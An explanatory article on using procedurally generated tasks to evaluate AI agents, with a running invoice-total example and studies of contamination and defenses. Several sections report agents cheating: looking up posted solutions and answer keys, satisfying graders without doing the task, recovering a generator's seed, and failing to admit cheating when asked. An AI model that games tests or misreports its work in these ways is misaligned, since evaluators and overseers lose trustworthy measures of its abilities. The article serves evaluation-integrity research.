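# Procedurally generated test environments as a defense against memorized or looked-up answers

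## What a generated test is and what it is meant to measure

A procedurally generated test gets its tasks from a computer program instead of a fixed list. Each time someone runs the test, the program makes a new version of the task and its correct answer, so a test-taker gains little from having seen an old version. Educational testers developed the idea for human examinees in the 1950s and 1960s. AI researchers now apply it to agents, mainly to find out whether an agent can do a kind of task or has only seen the answer before.

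An AI agent is usually a language model with tools that let it list and open files on a computer, run commands and respond to the results. To test an agent, evaluators place it in an environment, a self-contained computer system that holds everything the task needs. They give it an instruction and a limited number of steps, then run a grader, often a program that checks the agent's answer or the final state of the files. For example, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, gives every model the same prompt, container (the isolated environment), step limit and grader, and five attempts at each task.

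Many tests of this kind are public, so outsiders can check and reuse them, but the answers also circulate. People post solutions and copy the tasks into other datasets, and developers train the next models on text from the same web. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, advises evaluators to check for this problem first and, if a public benchmark is older than the model, to treat a strong score as an upper bound on the model's ability, because it may reflect recall. One remedy is to have experts keep writing new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* took this approach and compared its tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets to make sure none was a duplicate. But a handwritten task stays fresh only until its solution gets out, and then somebody has to write another, whereas a program can generate a replacement with almost no extra work.

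### Generator, template, instance and seed

In a hypothetical test, an agent receives a company's folder tree and must report the total of the unpaid invoices. The tree has one folder per client, and each folder holds a few text files, one per invoice, with a number, a date, an amount and the word "paid" or "unpaid". If the evaluators published a single tree whose answer was 18,342.50, any agent that had seen that figure could pass without opening a file.

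The evaluators write a generator, a program that builds trees. It works from a template that has fixed parts, such as the instruction and the way the grader checks the answer, and blanks, such as the names and amounts. The generator fills in the blanks to produce an instance, which is one concrete tree with one right answer. It computes that answer by keeping a running total of the amounts it labels unpaid, so nobody has to solve the task by hand.

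Templates vary widely in how many new questions they can produce. *The interactive reading task*, a paper on generating test questions, gives about the simplest template possible: X + Y = ?, where X and Y are whole numbers from 0 to 9. It has only 100 instances, so an agent could answer them all from a lookup table without being able to add.

The blanks need random values, which computers normally get from a procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence. The sequence looks random, but the seed determines it completely. With seed 4127, for example, the first value sets how many clients the company has, the next picks the first client's name, and so on until the tree is complete. Seed 4128 produces a different tree. Running seed 4127 again with the same code reproduces the first tree exactly.

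An evaluator can create fresh tasks by drawing a new seed, the number that determines the generated environment, after a model's training has ended. Keeping the seed on file lets the evaluator give a second agent the same file tree, or lets a sceptic rerun a disputed failure. *Tev* (2026), a set of 1,170 environments for training agents, generates each environment from a freshly seeded world and compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from the files, to confirm that different seeds gave different trees. The same agent may still pass a task on one run and fail it on another with the same seed, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random.

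Exact repetition also depends on generating the tasks with ordinary code. Some test builders ask a language model to write the tasks instead. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) points out that the data and scripts are then not enough to specify the test. The record must also include the prompts and the model's version, because the same prompt given to another model would produce a different benchmark.

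### Four depths of variation

A new seed changes only the parts of the test that can vary under the template. How much an agent can carry over from an old instance therefore depends on how deeply those changes alter the task.

| Depth | What the generator changes in the invoice test | What an agent can still reuse from an old instance |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Client names, invoice numbers, dates, amounts | The whole procedure, down to a ready-made script |
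| Parameters | Number of files, depth of the folders | The procedure, if it copes with larger trees |
| Structure | Folder layout, file formats, available tools | The idea of what to look for and add up |
| Rules | What counts as unpaid | General skill at reading a rule and applying it |

Surface variation defeats an agent that has memorized 18,342.50, but not one that has memorized a ten-line script for adding up the files. Surface changes need not be trivial. *WeightBench* (2026) tests whether language models can analyze and edit the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. An agent could memorize where the known flaws are in openly available networks. *WeightBench* therefore regenerates the networks from fresh seeds, and rotates and reorders their internal dimensions without changing how they behave. A memorized position then no longer points to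 the flaw.

Changing a test's parameters tends to change its difficulty, but some parameters matter more than others. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*, a 2026 paper on the statistics of generated tests, gives the example of a memory test in which people memorize a list of numbers. Three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones, so the number of digits sets the difficulty. Which numbers appear should hardly matter, as long as the test writers leave out easy ones such as 222. Some designers raise the difficulty on purpose. *WeightBench* sets the size of a task by the formula v(L) = v₀ × g^L, where L is the difficulty level, v₀ a base size and g a growth factor. In one task, the agent has to find "dead" neurons by tracing a network's logic through 3 hidden layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2. The next level would need 27 layers,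 which is above the current cap of 24.

Once the structure varies, the ten-line script fails. Half of the invoices may now be spreadsheets, the folders may be organized by month instead of by client, and the search tool that worked last time may be missing, so the agent has to inspect the environment before it can act.

The deepest change a generator can make is to the rules. In one tree a part-paid invoice counts in full, in another only the outstanding remainder counts, and in a third an invoice becomes "unpaid" thirty days after its due date. Each tree then needs a policy document that states its rule, or the agent could only guess. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), the experts who wrote CL-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Dou and colleagues, invented complete legal systems for fictional countries and programming languages with their own syntax,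 and altered real definitions and historical events. When the evaluators removed the supplied material, OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks, so what it knew from training was of almost no use. But people wrote these contexts, and each took about 20 hours of expert work. A generator that varies rules can only combine alternatives that its programmers thought of, and an agent that meets enough instances may learn the full set.

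### What the score is supposed to stand for

Evaluators use the invoice test to measure an ability, which testing specialists call the construct. The US National Academies describe a construct as the abstract skill, attribute or domain of knowledge that a test measures. For the invoice test, it might be "finding scattered records and combining them under a stated rule", or something much narrower, such as "adding up amounts in text files". A template with only surface variation could measure the narrow construct quite well but would measure the broad one poorly.

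The standard way to think about a single score comes from classical test theory, which splits it in two:

X = T + E

X is the score the evaluators observe. T, the true score, is the average the same test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. E, the error, is the difference between X and T on this attempt, and it averages zero over many attempts.

More testing reduces the effect of random error, but not of bias, which pushes scores in one direction however long the test is. Suppose an agent gets 70% of invoice trees right in the long run. Its score will typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points on ten independent trees (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10), and by about 1.4 points on a thousand. Now suppose the grader rejects correct totals written with a decimal comma, and a fifth of the trees, no harder than the rest, require one. The expected score falls to 56%,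 and running more trees will tend to bring the measured score closer to 56%, not 70%.

In the equation, T is the average score on this test, so it includes the effect of the grader's fault. A "true" score in this technical sense can therefore misrepresent the construct, which is why testers distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is the consistency of scores, formally defined as the variance of T divided by the variance of X across a group of test-takers. It is the share of the differences between their scores that reflects something stable. For most purposes the National Academies prefer a related figure, the standard error of measurement, which puts a range around a score, like a pollster's margin of error. The textbook chapter *Validity* cites the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support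 the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A test can be perfectly reliable even when its grader is faulty, or when it is public and every strong model has memorized the key.

Confounds threaten a test's validity, and generated tests are especially open to them. A confound is something other than the construct that changes with the version of the test and shifts the score. Suppose evaluators compare an old public tree with fresh ones, and the fresh trees happen to contain scanned documents. If scores are lower on the fresh trees, the agent may have memorized the old answer, or it may read scans badly.

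### From item forms to agent tests

Educational testers met most of these problems before anyone tested a language model. In 1955 the statistician Frederic Lord defined "randomly parallel" tests, whose questions are drawn at random from one large pool. In 1968 Wells Hively and two colleagues made the first well-known attempt to generate the pool by rule. *Randomly Parallel Tests*, by David Foster and Jennifer Palmer of Caveon, a test-security company with a product of this kind to promote, describes what prompted the work. Trainees in the Job Corps, a US federal education and work program, were skipping their arithmetic lessons and going straight to the test. When they failed, they asked which answers they had got wrong and immediately took the same test again. Hively's group wrote "item forms", sets of rules for producing arithmetic problems, and made each trainee's test by drawing one problem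 at random from each form. The tests were highly reliable, but it was less clear whether the scores generalized to the whole domain of arithmetic.

A computer program for such forms followed in 1969. Computer-based testing later made the cost of writing questions a pressing problem, because it constantly exposes them. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, combined two published estimates: a 40-question adaptive exam with two sittings a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and an expert-written question costs $1,500 to $2,500. The bank alone would then cost $3 million to $5 million. They call the template an item model and note that others had called it a schema, blueprint, frame, shell or form. Names for the generated questions vary too. Gierl and Lai call them isomorphic when they are about equally hard, and variants when they are not. A 2005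 study for the US national school assessment, quoted in *Investigating Alternative Approaches for Analyzing Item/Task Model Data* (Olsen, Olsen and Smith, 2010), uses "variant" for any generated question.

The method rests on two premises, both stated in that 2005 study. A tester must be able to describe a class of questions precisely enough for a computer to produce them, and must understand what makes them hard well enough to skip trying out each one on real test-takers. For the invoice test, the first takes only ordinary programming, but it is much harder to be sure that the second holds.

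AI researchers got the idea from computer games, some of which had generated a new dungeon for every play since around 1980. In the late 2010s, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, began using generated levels to test whether an agent had learned a game or only the levels it had practised. In the 2020s, researchers began testing language models this way, first with templates for mathematics problems and later with entire environments.

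### When scores differ between instances

Suppose an agent passes the invoice test on seed 4127 and fails on seed 4128. It may lack the general ability and have a procedure that happens to work on the first tree. It may have been unlucky and would pass seed 4128 on most other attempts. Or the second test may be harder, for example because its tree holds 300 invoices and the first held 40.

Repeated runs on seed 4128 would show whether the low score was bad luck, but not whether the agent's skill is narrow or the tree is harder, because either would keep the score low. To distinguish between those two explanations, the evaluators need independent evidence of how hard the two trees are, and they need to have decided what they are measuring. If that includes keeping track of hundreds of records, then failure on the larger tree is a finding about the agent. If they only wanted to know whether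 the agent can apply a rule about unpaid invoices, the extra 260 files are a confound.

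## How answers leak, and which leaks a fresh instance stops

There are at least five ways for an agent to pass the invoice test without solving it on its own. The model may have seen the right total during training. The agent may find the total on the web during the test, or find a walkthrough that explains how to get it. The evaluators may have left the answer in a file that the agent can open. The grader may pass a report even though the agent never added anything up. A new tree makes an old total useless, but does much less about walkthroughs and nothing about leftover files or a bad grader.

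| Route to an unearned pass | In the invoice test | Does a fresh instance stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling an answer from training | The model's training data included the total 18,342.50 | Yes: the new tree has a different total |
| Finding a posted answer | The agent finds 18,342.50 on a web page during the test | Yes, unless somebody has posted the new total too |
| Finding a posted method | The agent finds a walkthrough with a script for adding up the files | Only if the new tree differs enough to break the script |
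| Finding solution files in the environment | The generator saves the total in a folder that the agent can read | No: the generator does the same in every tree |
| Satisfying the grader without doing the task | The grader checks the report's format and ignores the total | No: every tree has the same grader |

A model can recall answers if its training data included test material, a problem called training contamination. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, illustrates the possible effect with GSM1k, a set of new problems written to closely match a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems.

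Solution lookup happens during the test, so it can affect even a benchmark released after the model, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out. A fresh invoice tree is safe from most lookup because its total did not exist until the evaluators ran the generator. The evaluators lose that protection if they reuse the tree, or if they publish the generator with the seed, since anyone could then rebuild the tree and its answer.

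A predictable generator can also leak answers. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built test cases to show this in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* In one, an agent recovered the generator's seed and made the best choice in every round. In another, a pattern in the generator's output raised the agent's score from 0.018 to 0.639 without any of the causal reasoning the task called for. A new seed would not have stopped either leak, because the weakness was in the generator itself.

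Like the ten-line script, posted methods still work when only surface details change, but not when the changes go deeper. They are harder to classify, because whether using one counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. Professionals often look things up, so a test of realistic office work should probably let an agent read a general guide to spreadsheets. A walkthrough of the test itself is different because it replaces the work that the evaluators want to observe.

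Generation can make the problems of leftover files and faulty graders worse. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to one hacking challenge in the test environment, where somebody had included it by accident. A mistake like this in a generator can spoil every instance, rather than the single task it would spoil in a handwritten benchmark, though the programmers only have to fix it once. A faulty grader can also affect every instance. Shao and colleagues describe a benchmark that gave full credit to an invalid submission, and changing the task's names or numbers would not have fixed that.

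### How often agents look up answers

Estimates range from 0.1% to 67%, depending on the benchmark, the agent's tools and what the auditors count. The low figures come from CAISI, which searched the logs of its own past tests. Hamin and Edelman summarize the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* and divide the cases into solution contamination, where the agent gets information that reveals the solution, and grader gaming.

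One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which contestants have to find a secret string called a flag. Past contestants have posted walkthroughs of many of the challenges. CAISI found four passes that relied on an online solution, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its older model o3 (0.3% of the logs in total). Another benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in open-source software. Later versions of the software already contain the fixes, and o3 passed two tasks by consulting them (0.1% of the logs). OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the grader's tests without properly fixing the bug (0.2% of the logs).

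CAISI treats these figures as lower bounds, since its search may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded.

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode reported a far higher figure on Cybench. They gave 22 newer models web search tools and 23 challenges of medium difficulty. With no rule against looking up solutions, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Newer models and ready-made search tools may explain some of the difference from CAISI's 0.3%. The counting methods also explain some of it. CAISI counted passes that an agent owed to cheating, as a share of all logs, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted every pass in which the agent had tried to cheat, as a share of passes.

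Agents sometimes cheat on challenges they could solve without cheating. When the instructions forbade lookup, cheated passes fell from 78 to 30, yet the overall pass rate stayed at about 42%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges without the rule, 11 of them with some cheating, and 20 with the rule, all without cheating. A sterner warning cut cheated passes to 11 and the pass rate to about 37%. Each model attempted each challenge only once per set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can shift a model's result by about four challenges. Still, cheating seems to have inflated the average score by less than the 15 percentage points they attribute to it.

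Evaluators can measure inflation directly by closing the leak and rerunning the questions whose answers leaked. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) did this at the data company Scale AI in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three Perplexity search agents on three public question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. On about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The rate was about 3.4% for Humanity's Last Exam and about 1% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

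When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the total score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by about half a point (0.034 × 15), which is small but enough to reorder models with nearly equal scores. The estimate is incomplete because the researchers only looked for copies on one site. But search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from that site, so the 3% share of affected questions does not apply to search agents in general.

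Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at more of the web and at different degrees of leakage. A deep research agent runs many searches and combines what it finds into an answer. The study distinguishes three types of contamination:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results point to pages connected with the benchmark, such as a copy of the dataset, instead of useful sources.
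- Question-context leakage: the agent retrieves the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent retrieves the question and the correct answer together.

The main experiments ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but to less than 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it came across the correct answer, and 79% of the time one step later. Seeing the question without the answer did not reliably help. MedMCQA runs in which the agent saw only the question did worse than those in which it found only benchmark metadata (62% against 84%), possibly because the agent searches longer when a question is hard.

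Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. The largest effect was on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions with no sign of leakage. This comparison assumes the questions with and without signs of leakage are equally hard. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added two points at most, so the 4% estimate is probably too high.

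An agent can find many leaked answers without its score rising much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical set. But it scored 97% without web search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it.

Anthropic had to correct published scores because of leaked answers. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test how well an agent can search the web, so evaluators cannot disconnect the agent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection method flagged 11 answers from a multi-agent version. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it nearly four times as much. In at least one case, a model identified the benchmark and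 obtained its answer key.

The 67% comes from Shao and colleagues' audit of 15 agent benchmarks. In Frontier Science, which sets research problems taken from published papers, 331 of 494 passing runs showed evidence of a shortcut. In most of these, the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 on average, and the others 0.40. The audit found no shortcuts in five other sets of tasks. The rates cannot be compared directly across benchmarks, because several come from runs that the auditors had already picked out as suspicious. But an agent with web access can look up the answer when a task asks it to derive something that is already in print.

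### Other defenses and what they cost

Evaluators had ways of dealing with leaks before they turned to generation, and most of them cover something that a fresh instance does not.

| Defense | What it stops or catches | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating fresh instances | Recalled and posted answers | Leftover files, faulty graders and many posted methods | Building the generator and keeping instances equally hard |
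| Blocking the web | Posted answers and methods | Recall, leftover files, faulty graders | Agents lose documentation and software downloads |
| Secret test sets | Recalled and posted answers, until the questions get out | Leftover files, faulty graders | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
| Regularly replaced questions | Recalled and posted answers, for a while | Leftover files, faulty graders, new leaks | A constant supply of new questions |
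| Transcript review | Lookup and grader gaming that show up in the log | Most recall, and whatever the reviewers miss | Reading thousands of long logs |

Blocking the web is the simplest way to prevent online lookup, but agents also use it legitimately. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that they mostly used it to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI therefore decided to run its coding tests offline and to allow software installation and a short list of approved sites in its hacking tests, but a test of web search needs broader access.

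Blocking Hugging Face leaves copies elsewhere reachable, and even a carefully chosen set of sources can contain the answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to rely on restricted sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. It reached no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in PubMed.

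Keeping a test secret protects both the answers and the walkthroughs, but only while it stays secret. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of science questions, had restricted access on Hugging Face, but other users posted open copies. Some of those users also removed the canary string, a marker that lets AI developers recognize test material and exclude it from training. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators share the logs for a representative sample of tasks and withhold the rest.

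Keeping the questions secret does not fix a faulty grader, either. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, includes some private tasks. In 4.8% of the logs, an agent achieved the required effect without exploiting the flaw being tested. This was the highest rate of successful cheating CAISI reported among the three benchmarks.

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly. *Autonomous Research Agents* names LiveBench and AntiLeakBench as examples, and describes the argument that only tests built after a model's training cutoff offer lasting protection. Each new batch works like a set of fresh instances, though handwritten questions cost more and may vary in difficulty between batches. Shao and colleagues warn that new tasks can still have an old leak. If every batch takes its problems from published papers, the agent can still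 search for those papers.

Transcript review covers the widest range of shortcuts, but it finds them only after they happen. According to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each the length of dozens of pages. Few teams could read them all, so evaluators use language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system with three reviewer models. Each gets the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked the successful ones.

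Automatic reviewers miss some cases. The one that Shao and colleagues built caught 29 of the 38 cases in which people had found copying from a source. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that theirs overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious patterns. Asking the agent doesn't solve the problem, because AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. A model that recalls an answer may leave no evidence in the log, so evaluators have to look for statistical signs of memorization instead.

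Clear rules take almost no effort to add and help reduce cheating, as the Cybench results show, but they do not remove the opportunity to cheat. Even under the strongest warning, eight of the 22 models produced at least one cheated pass. CAISI also found that some of its rules were too broad and forbade research that a human expert would normally do.

For the invoice test, the evaluators can combine most of these defenses with little effort. Adding up local files does not require the web, so they can disconnect the agent from it. They can run the generator on a separate machine, copy only the finished tree into the agent's environment and keep the answer with the grader. Before testing any agent, they can check that the grader rejects blank reports and wrong totals. An agent could still already know a method for solving the test, from a walkthrough in its training data or from practice on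 the generator. To make that method fail, the evaluators have to vary more than the names and amounts.

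## Choosing what to vary and building the generator

The evaluators begin by writing down the construct, which is what they want to measure, because it determines how much more they should vary. If the construct is "finding scattered payment records and combining them under a written rule", the generator has to spread the invoices over several folders, because an agent that finds them all in one place would not have to search. Each tree also needs a policy document that states the rule. Mental arithmetic is not part of the construct, so the agent may write a script to add up the amounts.

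The evaluators then list what must stay the same in every tree. The list includes the instruction, step limit, installed software, answer format and grader, because changing any of them could shift the score for reasons unrelated to finding and combining records. But an agent can memorize anything that never changes. Knowing the step limit in advance does little harm, whereas if the policy document always has the same name and folder, an agent that has seen one tree can skip part of the search. An item should come off the list if knowing it in advance would save the agent some of the work the evaluators want to observe.

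### What each depth protects and what it puts at risk

| Depth | Example | What it guards against | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | New client names and amounts | A remembered total | Little, but a memorized script still works |
| Parameters | 300 invoices instead of 40 | A script or habit that only suits small trees | Equal difficulty between trees |
| Structure | Spreadsheets sorted by month instead of text files sorted by client | A memorized script | The score may depend on skill with spreadsheets |
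| Rules | Part-paid invoices count in full, in part or not at all | Applying the rule from an old tree | The test may measure a different ability |

Deeper changes can alter what the test measures. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent can open 40 invoices one at a time but not 300, so the larger tree also tests whether the agent thinks of writing a script. Rule changes carry the greatest risk. If the generator produces a policy under which an invoice is unpaid when the client's name contains the letter K, no agent will have memorized it, but agents might score low only because they hesitate to follow absurd instructions. Absurd rules suit a test of learning arbitrary systems, but for a test of office work, the generator should draw its rules from those a real company might use.

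A reasonable policy is to vary the test only as deeply as needed to break the shortcut evaluators are worried about, and to give each level of variation its own switch in the code. If names, file formats and rules all change at once and scores fall, nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

### Ranges, answers and checks

Every blank in the template needs a range of allowed values. The invoice generator might draw between 3 and 12 clients and between 40 and 60 invoices. The generator also needs constraints that link the blanks. No invoice should fall due before it is issued, and the unpaid invoices should span at least three folders. Without a minimum number of unpaid invoices, some folder trees would have none, and an agent could pass by giving up and reporting zero.

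*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to generate algorithmic problems on demand. It has 44 tasks: 29 easy ones such as adding or comparing numbers, 5 involving number sequences, and 10 hard puzzles such as Sudoku. The sequence and puzzle tasks come in 117 variations. The generator draws lists of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 for arithmetic, and leaves 30 to 50 cells empty for Sudoku.

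According to Srivastava and colleagues, each BeyondBench task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. Even if a model had trained on 10¹² of them, a fresh instance would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching one. But their formal argument counts combinations of settings and seeds, and different seeds can produce the same instance. The template X + Y = ? has 100 instances however many seeds there are. One BeyondBench task is to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. With n between 4 and 12, that gives only nine instances unless the generator adds starting constraints. Evaluators should therefore count distinct instances rather than seeds.

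BeyondBench guards only against memorized instances. A model that has learned a general method for Sudoku is meant to pass, because Srivastava and colleagues want to measure whether models can carry out such methods. They also report that models scoring over 90% on GSM8K, a fixed set of school arithmetic problems, score about 50% on generated problems, and conclude that fixed benchmarks overestimate reasoning. This is weak evidence of memorization, because their chart compares the fixed benchmarks with BeyondBench's hard puzzles, which require different skills.

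Evaluators have to measure how a parameter's range affects difficulty, because values that should make a task harder can make it easier. In BeyondBench's cryptarithmetic puzzles, where each letter stands for a digit, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because extra letters rule out more wrong answers.

The generator should compute the answer from the same values that it writes into the files. Otherwise, even rounding can make the expected answer wrong. Suppose three unpaid invoices each have an internal value of 10.004. The files show 10.00 three times, so the agent correctly reports 30.00, but the generator adds the unrounded values and gets 30.01. Rounding each amount before using it anywhere prevents this error.

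For Sudoku and similar puzzles, whose answers are hard to compute directly, BeyondBench runs a solver that searches for every valid solution. It skips puzzles that have none and accepts any valid solution when there are several. The invoice evaluators can also write a simple solver that opens the finished files, reads the policy and adds up the unpaid amounts without access to the generator's variables. If its total differs from the generator's, there is an error in the tree, the generator or the solver.

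The correct answer to an instance can be too long for a particular model to write. Solving the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of n disks between pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Srivastava and colleagues' BeyondBench allows about 12 tokens (word fragments) per move, so 8 disks need 3,060 tokens and 10 disks need 12,276. If the expected output exceeds 85% of a model's limit, BeyondBench reduces the problem size by a fifth, and repeats this until the output fits. This keeps the test feasible, but models with different limits may get problems of different sizes, which confounds comparisons between them.

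The evaluators should next remove duplicates and trivial cases. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so it misses trees that differ only in one client's name. To catch these near-copies, the evaluators can replace all the names with placeholders before comparing. To find trivial trees, they can try a few simple shortcuts, such as always answering zero, adding up every invoice whether paid or not, or reading only the first folder. They should discard any tree for which a shortcut gives the right total.

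Discarding instances changes the mix of those that remain. If large trees fail the checks more often than small ones, the finished test will contain too many small trees. The evaluators should therefore log how many instances they rejected and why, along with the seed, the settings and the exact version of the code. They need the code version because the same seed can produce a different instance after the code changes. For example, if a programmer adds a random telephone number for each client, the generator draws an extra random value per client, every later value shifts, and seed 4127 no longer produces the old tree.

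The record also shows which instances are no longer fresh. BeyondBench's code is public, and Srivastava and colleagues state that they used seed 42 for all their experiments, so testing a later model requires a new seed.

### Changing tools and data together

Structural changes are harder to program because the parts of an environment depend on each other. If the invoices change from text files to spreadsheets, the agent needs a tool that can open them, and any instructions that mention text files need rewriting.

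*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tracks these dependencies with a graph. The graph's points are kinds of data, such as a user's ID or an order number, and its arrows show how they connect, including which tools lead from one to another. ProEvolve, the paper's system, uses a language model to propose a change to the graph and then write matching tools, tests and data schemas, which define the fields in each record.

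They started with an online shop that had 51 tools and applied 50 separate chains of three changes to it. The first change in each chain added a feature, such as a wish list. The second added shortcuts that do in one call what previously took several. The third removed tools or data, as happens when a company shuts down a service. This produced 200 environments with a total of 3,000 tasks and 384 different tools. The 200 include the original shop once for every chain, so there are 151 different environments.

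The graph also made the environments more varied. Without it, the same language model added about twice as many tools per chain (21.0 versus 10.8), but only 39% of them were unique, compared with 65% when it used the graph.

Of the 150 changed shops, 144 (96%) had no serious tool defect. In a smaller airline-booking trial, 13 of 15 environments had none. A single mistake could break many tests in an environment. In one shop, a missing import (the line that loads standard code) broke 36.

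Even tools that work correctly may not be enough to complete a task. Li and colleagues examined a sample of steps that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed and found that about 20–25% were impossible with the tools provided. Some tasks, for example, required the agent to start a live chat. These steps got through even though ProEvolve creates a reference run for every task, and a language model that reviewed 200 tasks gave none a failing grade for feasibility. Impossible steps make agents look less capable than they are. Their share of the failures stayed roughly constant across versions, so they probably don't explain why scores changed so much between versions.

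The scores below are the percentage of steps at which the agent obtained the required facts, whichever tools it used.

| Model | Original shop | Feature added | Shortcuts added | Tools or data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

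Qwen3-235B did best in the original shop, GPT-5 in the next two versions and DeepSeek-V3.2, narrowly, in the last. Li and colleagues conclude that a test in one fixed environment can hide an agent's weaknesses. That is plausible, but these results come from one of the 50 chains, and each version had its own set of 15 tasks. GPT-5 may have dropped from 77% to 45% because it did badly without the missing tools, or because the last 15 tasks were harder. The invoice evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by making pairs of trees with the same invoices and rule, one with text files and one with spreadsheets. Any difference in scores within a pair would then come from the format or from run-to-run luck.

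### Generating whole sets of rules

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) varies the rules themselves. The system turns a short theme into a small text-based game. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code in three layers: the rules, what the agent can observe, and how the game displays those observations. Each game cost $4.12 on average.

A language model wrote all 100 themes. A person then pointed out gaps and contradictions in 25 of them, and the model rewrote those. One original theme described a dream with "weird physics" where there "might be" a special key. The revised version specified three colors of door, a limit of 40 steps and a portal that works only for an agent holding the key.

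Each game had to pass three checks. A simple agent played it briefly to see whether it crashed. The system then generated several levels and checked, among other things, that the goal was reachable. Finally, two models played the levels. Zhang and colleagues discarded the game if the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, consistently beat the stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.1, because they took this as a sign that the rewards were close to random.

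| Themes | Number | Ran without crashing | Also produced valid levels | Also passed the two-model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 75 | 66 | 64 | 45 (60%) |
| Human review | 25 | 24 | 23 | 20 (80%) |

Human review seems to help, mostly at the last stage, but with only 25 reviewed themes, some of the 20-point difference could be luck. Both models in the two-model check were also among the seven that Zhang and colleagues later tested. The check had already removed games on which GPT-4o-mini beat DeepSeek-V3.1, so GPT-4o-mini's last place in the final results is not independent evidence that the games measure skill.

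They chose 36 of the 65 surviving games, aiming for varied rules and leaving out games that were too easy or too hard. An agent's score is its reward as a percentage of an estimated maximum, averaged over three runs. OpenAI's o3 came first with 48.7%, followed by GPT-5 (46.8%), Claude Sonnet 4 (40.7%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (39.4%), DeepSeek-V3.1 (34.0%), Kimi K2 (31.5%) and GPT-4o-mini (12.0%).

Eight of the 36 games had reversed meanings. In such a game, poison might restore health and water reduce it, so an agent that relies on the usual meanings of words makes mistakes. The models averaged 40.7% on these games and 34.9% on the 28 ordinary ones, although Zhang and colleagues had expected the reversed games to be harder. Six of the seven models did better on the reversed games.

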